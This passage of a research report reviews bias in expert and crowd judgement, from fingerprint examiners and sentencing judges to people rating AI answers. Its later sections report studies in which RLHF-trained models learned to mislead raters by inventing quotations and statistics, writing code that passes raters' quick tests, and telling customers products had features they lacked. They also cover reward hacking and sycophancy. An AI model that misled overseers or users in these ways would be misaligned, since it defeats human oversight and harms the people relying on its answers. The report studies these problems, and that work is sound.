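Examiners were also more likely to share a wrong exclusion than a false match. No two examiners made the same false match in either test, so a second independent opinion would have caught every one. Ulery and colleagues calculated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair 0.3% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the actual rate was about 0.85%. In one matching pair, a finger had apparently twisted as it touched the surface, distorting the ridge pattern. Thirteen of 29 examiners said the prints came from different people,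 and none recognised the match. The distortion led them to the same mistake without any misleading case information.

Neither test measured the effect of context, because the examiners received no case information. As with closely matched musicians, such information should change conclusions most often when the evidence is borderline, but even a small effect on clear cases could matter. Suppose an examiner declares a match when the perceived similarity of two prints passes a threshold, and that perceived similarity varies between examinations of the same pair with a standard deviation of 1 point. For a pair that averages 3 points below the threshold, case information that adds 1 point raises the chance of a declared match from 0.1% to 2.3%. An experiment with a few dozen clear non-matches could easily miss that increase, but the additional false matches would be disastrous for the people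 wrongly accused.

Borderline pairs are common, at least among prints as difficult as those in the 2011 test. Examiners were unanimous on only 48% of the matching pairs and 33% of the non-matching pairs. Many of the disagreements were between a definite conclusion and an inconclusive one, so a mild story seems more likely to move an examiner into or out of "inconclusive" than to change their conclusion from a match to a non-match.

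### Larger tests of case information

Researchers who tested larger groups generally found weaker effects than Dror did, and sometimes found effects in an unexpected direction. Lisa Hall and Emma Player gave 70 examiners from London's Metropolitan Police the same poor-quality print, supposedly from a £50 note. Half read that the case was a forgery and half that it was a murder. According to Pacific Standard, half of the murder group said they felt emotionally affected, compared with 6% of the forgery group, but the two groups reached very similar conclusions.

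Dror objected that people must believe a story is real before it can fully influence them. Hall and Player replied that the examiners had not known the purpose of the study and that their final decisions were what mattered. Another reason for caution is that the seriousness of a crime is not evidence of whether the suspect left the print, whereas examiners who heard the Madrid story were given the answer.

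In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave six pairs of prints to 43 examiners and 86 medical students, and told some of them what a competent examiner or an internationally known expert had supposedly concluded. The examiners made four errors and the students made 46, though there were twice as many students. The supposed conclusions influenced both groups, the students more strongly, but they made the examiners more reluctant to declare a match. This caution protects innocent people, but it is still a response to what the examiners were told, and it can cause them to miss real matches.

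The police department in Miami-Dade, Florida, ran a larger test of the same kind. Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014), in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, recruited 109 examiners and asked many of them to check earlier conclusions. In the condition meant to bias them, examiners saw two earlier conclusions instead of one.

| | Ordinary check | Two previous conclusions shown |
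|---|---|---|
| Agreed with another examiner's correct match | 487 of 517 (94.2%) | 178 of 244 (73.0%) |
| Agreed with another examiner's false match | 0 of 15 | 3 of 85 (3.5%) |
| Repeated their own correct match | 980 of 1,036 (94.6%) | 233 of 250 (93.2%) |

Three examiners' decisions endorsed a false match after an earlier verification, and none did without one. That difference could easily be chance, because at a true error rate of 3.5%, a set of 15 checks would contain no such errors 59% of the time. The first row is more surprising. Examiners agreed with correct matches much less often when they learned that someone had already verified them. Pacheco and colleagues used different prints in the two conditions, which could explain some or all of this drop. The ordinary check also gave examiners context, because it told them what a colleague had concluded.

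The most recent of these experiments, reported in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024), varied how much case information examiners and students received before comparing fingerprints and shoe prints. Withholding the information made no detectable difference. The examiners were better than the students at fingerprints but no better at shoe prints, so their skill did not carry over to a closely related task.

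Context probably affects some difficult comparisons, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025), from OSAC, the organisation that develops forensic standards in the United States, still lists the question as a medium-priority research need.

### When the story is evidence

Some examiners took the original findings as an insult. Martin Leadbetter, then chairman of Britain's Fingerprint Society, wrote that an examiner swayed by stories was either incapable of the job or so immature that he should look for work at Disneyland. But the five examiners in the first experiment were experienced. David Charlton, one of the researchers, ran a police fingerprint laboratory, and before the results came in he had been certain that none of the five would change their minds.

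The critics' complaint about the sample of five was stronger. Dror and colleagues answered that if they had tested ten times as many examiners and nobody else had changed their conclusion, roughly 10% (8%, to be exact) would still have been susceptible. That follows only if the story caused all four changes, which the experiment could not establish.

Another objection is that researchers choose unusually hard prints. Dror largely accepts that context matters most for these. In his earlier experiments with students, emotional stories influenced judgements of ambiguous pairs but had little effect on clear ones. The objection applies less to the Madrid experiment, because the examiners had originally considered those pairs clear and definite matches.

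Some case information is useful, too. An examiner who learns that a print came from a knife or a steering wheel can allow for the pressure of the grip, which distorts the ridges. A confession is good evidence of guilt, but an examiner can't learn anything about the ridges from it, and the court will hear about it separately.

Suppose a fingerprint comparison by itself multiplies the odds of guilt by 100, and a confession multiplies them by 10. A jury that combines the two should multiply the odds by 1,000. But if the examiner has already let the confession raise the fingerprint factor to 1,000, the jury will multiply by 10 again and reach 10,000, counting the confession twice.

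The same problem arises when a second examiner knows the first one's conclusion. In the tests by Ulery and Hicklin, examiners working independently never repeated each other's false matches, yet four experts wrongly matched a print to Mayfield. The two prints were remarkably similar, which may explain part of the agreement, but the court could not treat the four opinions as independent.

Seeing the suspect's sample can also change what an expert sees in the evidence. In a British murder case, a police expert could not read a blurred number plate in a security video, but gave an opinion on which characters were possible. After seeing the image beside the suspect's plate, he reached conclusions that conflicted with his first statement. Dror testified about this at the trial, and recommends that examiners record what they see in the raw evidence before receiving anything else.

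### A sentence from a roll of the dice

Judges have to turn the facts of a case into a number, such as months in prison, and a number they have just seen can pull their decision toward it. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave 52 German legal professionals a description of a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice to set the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice so that the total was always 3 or 9. Participants first said whether the sentence should be higher or lower than that number of months, and then chose a sentence. Those who rolled 9 chose about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled 3.

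The dice are important to the design because a real prosecutor's demand contains information, so a judge who moves partway toward it may be sensibly deferring to someone who knows the case. Judges who have just rolled dice know that the result has nothing to do with the case. Still, the case was hypothetical, the sample was small, and the participants had to compare the number with a possible sentence before choosing their own, which ordinary sentencing does not require.

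Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) had earlier tested a larger group of actual judges, asking 167 US federal magistrate judges to award damages for a severe injury. Some first had to rule on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The request plainly had no merit, but these judges awarded an average of $882,000, while the others averaged $1,249,000. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions and found that numbers influenced the decisions on average, though there were some signs of publication bias.

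Legal training still improves other judgements. Helm, McCormick and Reyna cite evidence in *Expert Decision making* that judges can distinguish between kinds of harm that jurors treat alike, although experts remain prone to many of the same biases as everyone else. Sentencing may be especially vulnerable to these biases because a judge can know exactly what a shoplifter did and still have no exact rule for converting it into months. Someone scoring an AI model's answer from one to ten faces a similar difficulty.

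## People rating AI answers: length, format, confidence and agreement

An AI model can give the same advice in two sentences or two pages, as a paragraph or a list, hesitantly or with complete confidence. Researchers can change how an answer reads and see whether its rating changes, much as Parr and colleagues did by dyeing wine. The effect of style is rarely as easy to isolate as the effect of the dye, because a longer or more confident answer usually has different content too.

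### Confident answers and missed mistakes

The early experiments relied on crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online and need no special training. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked about 60 answers in each tone. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

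| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are poor evidence that assertive answers contain more mistakes, because they come from only about 6, 12 and 14 faulty answers, and the researchers knew what they were testing and could see the tone. But the error rate crowdworkers reported fell by more than two thirds between the cautious and the assertive answers, and the researchers' checks don't suggest that the true rate fell too.

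Complicated language had no such effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and in 4.4% of those full of technical terms.

A separate group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed, though Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers may simply sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error lowered an answer's overall score much less than a refusal did. Crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, until the answers became repetitive.

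In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined another cue, agreement with the user. In a large set of comparisons, agreement with the user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. The researchers also showed crowdworkers questions that contained a misconception, and some chose a well-written answer that endorsed it over a correct one. The misconceptions belonged to an imaginary user, so this experiment doesn't measure how much people favour answers that agree with their own beliefs. That effect could be larger, judging by the conference authors who overrated favourable reviews of their own papers.

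Two studies from the same period included people with relevant expertise. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, asked experts and crowdworkers to compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. But people preferred ChatGPT only a minority of the time, and the two percentages don't measure how often the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

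### Correcting votes for style

A much larger collection of ratings comes from LMArena, a public ranking site that began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula used to train reward models on raters' choices.

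In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the group then running the site tried to separate what models say from how they say it. It added style to the formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, $z$ is the difference in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the weight voters give that difference. For length, $z$ starts from the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 words therefore counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words (0.33) than between answers of 520 and 500 words (0.02).

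A computer estimates all the scores and weights together. A model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so if models tend to win when their answer is longer, the estimate of $\gamma$ goes up. A model that wins because its answers are longer then gets a lower score, because the length term already accounts for those wins.

LMSYS estimated the weights for length and for three kinds of formatting:

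| | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting together | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The post says it normalised each difference but doesn't define the unit, which is usually one standard deviation. Assuming that unit and two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by one standard deviation wins 56% of the time, and by two, 62%. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 50.8% of the time. Lists look more than three times as influential when the formula leaves out length, mainly because long answers tend to contain more of them.

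Even a 56% chance of winning was enough to change the ranking. After the correction for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh, Grok-2 mini fell from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

The corrected ranking is still an imperfect measure of substance, though. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may go together, for instance when a model explains its reasoning. Suppose half of the 0.249 comes from longer answers covering more of the question. A model whose answers are one unit longer than its rivals' then deserves an advantage of about 0.125, but the correction removes the full 0.249. The correction could also be too small. If models ramble on questions they can't answer, their long answers will often be bad, and 0.249 will understate how much voters like length.

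In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* examined tone, using an AI model to sort answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. These raw figures don't account for which models wrote the answers, and the more cheerful models may also have been better. In the regression, the weight for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length, and the weight for emojis was almost zero. Voters also preferred very negative answers to mildly negative ones 65% of the time. One very negative answer that LMArena gives as an example flatly rejects a nonsensical question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, and voters may want bluntness in such cases.

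In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary conversations into comparisons partway through. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models made by the same company as the model they had already been talking to. The preference for the left has nothing to do with quality. The preference for the same company might reflect a liking for a familiar style, but a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that another of the company's models started. Arena now corrects for both.

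These weights can vary with the type of answer. In August 2025 the site found that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it went back to an uncorrected ranking for them while it investigated. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load.

### Professionals with an hour per comparison

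Most voters on a website spend little time on each answer and may know little about the subject. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of expert judgement. Its tasks came from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and engineers, with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

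Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when one called a tie and the other picked a winner. OpenAI's contractors had agreed about as often when they rated short answers for InstructGPT. One possible reason the graders agreed no more often than the contractors, despite having far more time and expertise, is that their tasks were much harder to compare.

Some of that 71% agreement was also easy to reach by chance. GPT-4o's work beat the human's only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. At GPT-5's rate of 39%, they would agree only 52% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did find the highest agreement on the weakest models, so graders must have agreed less than 71% of the time on some of the stronger ones. When they had other experts regrade a sample of the tasks GPT-5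 had lost, the experts judged GPT-5's work better about 23% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall with the graders, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, and stood out for the look of its documents and slides. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, such as calculating correctly and following instructions carefully, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. No one varied the formatting while keeping the content the same, so these results don't establish that experts reward looks over accuracy. Many of the formatting errors were also serious. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, which any client would notice.

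Patwardhan and colleagues came closer to an experiment when they gave GPT-5 a long set of instructions, mostly about checking layout. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions also told the model to check that its work met the task's requirements, so better content may explain part of the gain.

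Experts agree almost perfectly when the question is narrower. *MKA* (2026), another test of AI models on professional tasks, had three raters with relevant expertise decide whether each piece of work met specific requirements, such as containing a correctly calculated figure or a required field. Pairs of raters gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected from guessing. The tasks differ from those in GDPval, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in GDPval came from how graders weighed the merits of the work rather than from what they saw in it. High agreement on a checklist is also little evidence that the checklist contains the right questions.

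### Trained writers and ordinary readers

GDPval had no comparison group of untrained raters. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers with college degrees. Both groups read pairs of excerpts of up to 450 words, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model, that both imitated the style of an author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Without knowing which was which, they chose the better-written excerpt and the one closer to the author's style.

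In the first test, the researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions as the human writers. In the second, they *fine-tuned* ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make a preference sound stronger than it is. They divide the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that a reader picks the human one. Each pair has only one winner, so if a share $p$ of readers choose the AI excerpt, the ratio is

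$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers picked the AI excerpt 74% of the time. Converting all eight results gives the following shares:

| Share of choices for the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Better written, ordinary AI | 27% | 57% |
| Better written, fine-tuned AI | 58% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, ordinary AI | 29% | 51% |
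| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned AI | 74% | 80% |

The trained writers mostly rejected ordinary AI prose, while the general readers slightly preferred it. The writers also agreed with each other far more about which excerpt was better written. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41, against 0.08 for the general readers. Although the general readers agreed little more than chance would predict, their choices still favoured the AI overall, and a reward model trained on thousands of such choices would learn that slight preference.

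After fine-tuning, both trained writers and general readers preferred the AI. The fine-tuned model may simply have written better, or fine-tuning may have removed signs of machine writing that the trained writers had been reacting to. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the ordinary AI excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the ordinary excerpts, a one-point rise in the detector's score cut the odds that a trained writer would prefer the text by a factor of more than six. General readers were much less sensitive to these signs.

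Clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the writers' preferences. Clichés are a fault in literary prose as well as a sign of AI writing, so even that part isn't clearly a bias. The rest could come from other faults or from suspicion of anything that sounded like AI.

The human competition may also have been weaker than it sounds, because the writers were imitating another author in a short exercise, while the fine-tuned model had been trained on everything that author had published. The same trained writers wrote and judged the human excerpts, though they never judged their own. They had some reason to favour human work, which makes their preference for the fine-tuned model more convincing.

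### Guessing who wrote it

Experiments with labels have generally found that people like a painting or a piece of music less when they are told that AI made it. Hiding the label doesn't stop raters from guessing. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI and then named a favourite. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite, after allowing for differences between pictures and between people. This held for all 50 pictures, and the effect was about as strong for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones.

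Chen and colleagues can't fully tell whether people enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or take their enjoyment as evidence of a human artist. They also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who had written them. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to credit a human. Yet the AI poems received higher ratings on average, so suspicion of AI doesn't stop people from liking its work when they mistake it for a human's.

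These were members of the public judging art, but GDPval's graders could also have guessed where an answer came from. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files without changing the text. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader who recognised a model could have been influenced by an existing opinion of it, as Harman's staff were when they saw the loudspeakers. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

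In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025), 129 people scored the reasoning in two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by a human and one by an AI model. About nine in ten correctly identified the AI text, and on average they gave it the lower score. They also tended to praise everything about the text they preferred and criticise everything about the other, so their stated reasons may not reliably show what swayed them.

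### References that nobody checked

Some participants in that experiment preferred the AI text and praised it for citing relevant studies, which the model had invented. One group had been taught logical reasoning beforehand, and their comments were more about the arguments and less about their own feelings. But they gave the AI text about the same average score as the other group did (3.46 against 3.56), and they scored the human text lower (3.78 against 4.20). With only two texts, we can't tell how much the false references affected either group's scores.

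*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in a small study where evaluators scored unnamed AI models in three rounds. Plausible citations and good organisation hid errors from the evaluators, who also confused criteria such as correctness and relevance. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not have caused this shift.

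The evidence on references is therefore much weaker than the evidence on length. A better experiment would give raters the same answer with real references, invented references or none. If invented references raised the score as much as real ones, raters would be responding to the presence of references, not their content.

### When readers want the structure

Length, formatting and confidence sometimes make an answer better. Someone following a recipe needs a numbered list, a longer answer may cover a case that the shorter one missed, and a confident tone is appropriate when the answer is certain. A voter who prefers an answer for these reasons hasn't made a mistake, and subtracting points for its length or layout would be unfair.

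An experimenter can separate the merit from the bias by varying the layout and the correctness of an answer independently. Suppose a researcher writes a plain and a polished version of one correct answer, then adds the same error to a copy of each. Four groups of raters might give these average scores out of 100:

| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 76 |
| With the error | 60 | 73 |

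In this invented example, polish adds 6 points to the correct answer and 13 to the wrong one, so the penalty for the error shrinks from 10 points to 3. If polish only made the answer easier to read, it should help the wrong version no more than the correct one, and a clear layout might even make the error easier to spot. As with the loudspeakers, the cue has made raters respond less to quality.

The 6 points that polish adds to the correct answer could still be deserved. The researcher could test this by asking another group to use the answers, for example to follow the instructions or find a particular fact. If people with the polished version work faster or make fewer mistakes, at least some of the 6 points reflect a real benefit. If they do no better, the polish may only make the answer more pleasant to look at, which matters much less in a diagnosis than in a brochure.

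Existing studies supply parts of this design. The padded conference reviews kept the content fixed but contained no planted errors. Hosking and colleagues counted errors, but their instructions changed the content of the models' answers as well as the tone. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. GDPval's graders would be especially good participants, because they have the expertise and the time to check. A researcher could put a wrong formula into a spreadsheet, prepare a plain copy and a polished one, and test whether accountants given an hour catch the error equally often in both.

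## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead? A disputed experiment

Most of the outputs in the experiments so far came from people or models that had received no earlier feedback from the raters who judged them, whereas RLHF trains a model on such feedback. Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing to people, and reported at ICLR 2025 that it does. Other researchers then examined their code and found that much of the training was done without the information that separates right answers from wrong ones.

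### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

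Wen and colleagues used two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the reading questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They first taught each model to imitate good examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Raters judged outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. A specialised one was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, taken from an earlier experiment on debate. A general one was trained on 38,716 votes from Arena. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot study, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the rule gave a program full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its rewards had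 a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and 0.49 between people's verdicts and true correctness.

The raters had relevant skills. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged the programs. Wen and colleagues first gave both groups a practice round and dropped candidates who cheated, were careless or blindly agreed with the model. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

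### More approval, few more right answers

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them.

| | Reading, specialised reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

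The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase.

With the specialised reward model, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. This may be partly because Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as a rejection. Errors also rose much more than approval did. If correctness had stayed the same, those figures would mean that, per hundred outputs, raters accepted about 11 more wrong answers and rejected about 5 more right ones, so the arguments would have become less informative as well as more persuasive.

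On the reading task, the raters used the full three minutes for answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the result. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, because error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting. The programming result is the least certain of the three, because it depends on ten raters and only just reached statistical significance.

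Raters' comments help explain how the trained models persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In an answer about open-access journals, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with precise economic figures, and the rater gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments that seemed to support the wrong answer. The trained version was more consistent than the earlier one, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, a change raters noticed easily.

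Before training, the model's wrong programs usually failed the first test a rater wrote, but after training some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up following the code and relied on testing it. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the earlier version's passed 58.3%. The rater caught the error only in the earlier program, which was easier to read.

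### The missing passage

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) describe trying to build on these results. When they repeated the training on reading questions, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time without reading anything.

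The code contained two likely causes. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so an invented quotation could score as well as a real one. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, because the code cut its input to about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened text still settled the question, it said no in about 86 to 88% of cases.

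A model that answered the remaining questions perfectly and guessed on the others would be right about 56 or 57% of the time. Llama 2 started at about 52%, so careful reading could have raised its accuracy by only about five points. The reward model couldn't have reliably rewarded even that gain, because it couldn't check the answers. As with the listeners who could see the loudspeakers, the weight on quality, $w$, was close to zero. When neither the rater nor the model can determine which answer is true, training can only reward how persuasive an answer sounds.

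Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the general reward model and the model in training, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, whereas in the original experiment it had to choose first and justify its choice afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

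They made several changes at once, so they also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but again left out the full passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the passages, and the newer model alone can't explain it.

That version also complicates the claim that reward hacking disappeared. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, and without the passages, accuracy no longer fell. But the reward still rose while the model learned little about answering correctly, which is reward hacking in the broader sense used in this report. People might also have found the model's arguments more convincing, but nobody tested this.

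### What the repair leaves open

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings, the reading questions with the general reward model, and ran no human study. The repaired model was right more often, but we don't know whether its remaining mistakes became harder to catch. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. If raters' false positive rate also rose, from 41% to 65%, they would accept about 18 wrong answers per hundred outputs after training, compared with about 21 before. Users would be slightly better off overall, although raters would be more likely to accept any given wrong answer.

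The repair may also have given the reward model more help than necessary. The new prompts describe a check that marks each quotation as verified if it matches the passage word for word. Invented quotations were one of the original model's main tactics, so a working check would have made them much less effective. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this check from that of the passage itself. It also doesn't separate the benefit of showing the passage to the reward model from that of showing it to the model in training.

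The programming result is largely untested. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense code, which might explain why the programs became harder to read. But they did not train a model on a corrected programming setup.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained another version of the programming model on the full set of tests, so that only correct programs earned a reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two easiest tests. If both versions had the same length limits, those limits can't explain the difference, and the weak reward is the likelier cause. This makes the programming result more credible than the reading result. But it is still evidence about a rule that imitates hurried raters, not about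 a reward model fitted to human preferences, as in ordinary RLHF.

Wen and colleagues also tried to catch wrong programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Their detector did little better than guessing on the programming model, perhaps because that model's internal activity did not differ between its wrong programs and its right ones.

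### Are real raters any better informed?

A version of the criticism posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they had left the passage out on purpose, because a person with little time can't check a long document for every answer. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies without much computing power may have to do so. They added that they had never instructed or trained their models to deceive, and that a reward a model can exploit doesn't make the deception intentional.

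The first argument has some merit. The reviewers who missed most of the planted errors in medical papers showed that raters do skip documents. But someone with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation, as Wen's raters could, while a reward model without the passage cannot. Judges in the earlier debate experiments also lacked the passage, but they could see which quotations were genuine.

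But the argument about hurried raters doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model in training. The usual worry about RLHF is that a model that could find the right answer learns to give a persuasive wrong one, and training a model that can't find the right answer doesn't test this. Software often cuts long inputs, but a developer who noticed that this had made seven in eight questions unanswerable would surely fix the problem.

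The dispute over disclosure is less one-sided. Chandna and colleagues say the paper never mentions these features of the setup. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but few readers would have realised from this that the reward models were judging answers without the passage. The paper also describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline, which encouraged readers to assume that the passage was included.

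Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-known example is the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025. But they doubt that Wen's experiment shows how often models learn to mislead when paid raters supply the feedback.

### When only the model knows

In the re-examination, both the model and the reward model had access to the passage again. Two related studies tested the case in between, where the model has access to the truth but the rater does not.

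*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot to advise customers in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer could see at most the price. Another AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and rated the chatbot as soon as the conversation ended. A customer scored up to 1 point for buying a suitable product cheaply, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. As training continued, customers' satisfaction rose but their average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing.

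*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, examined what these chatbots claimed. The researchers set up cases in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. The table shows how often the chatbot, based on Llama 3 8B, said the product had the feature in each case.

| What the chatbot could see | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
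|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is the most worrying because the chatbot had the correct information and still said the opposite about two thirds of the time. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to possible answers in a multiple-choice test. These estimates suggested that it had not become much more confused about the products, but that its claims to customers now depended less on what it believed. Giving the model the facts was therefore not enough to make it report them truthfully when the rater couldn't check them.

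The result also suggests delaying the ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues showed the simulated customer what it had bought before it rated the chatbot. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and the customers' real benefit, and human users also had better outcomes in an experiment. The shop is a simple and rather extreme case, since customers knew almost nothing and the training ratings came from an AI model, but people do often rate advice before they learn whether it was any good.

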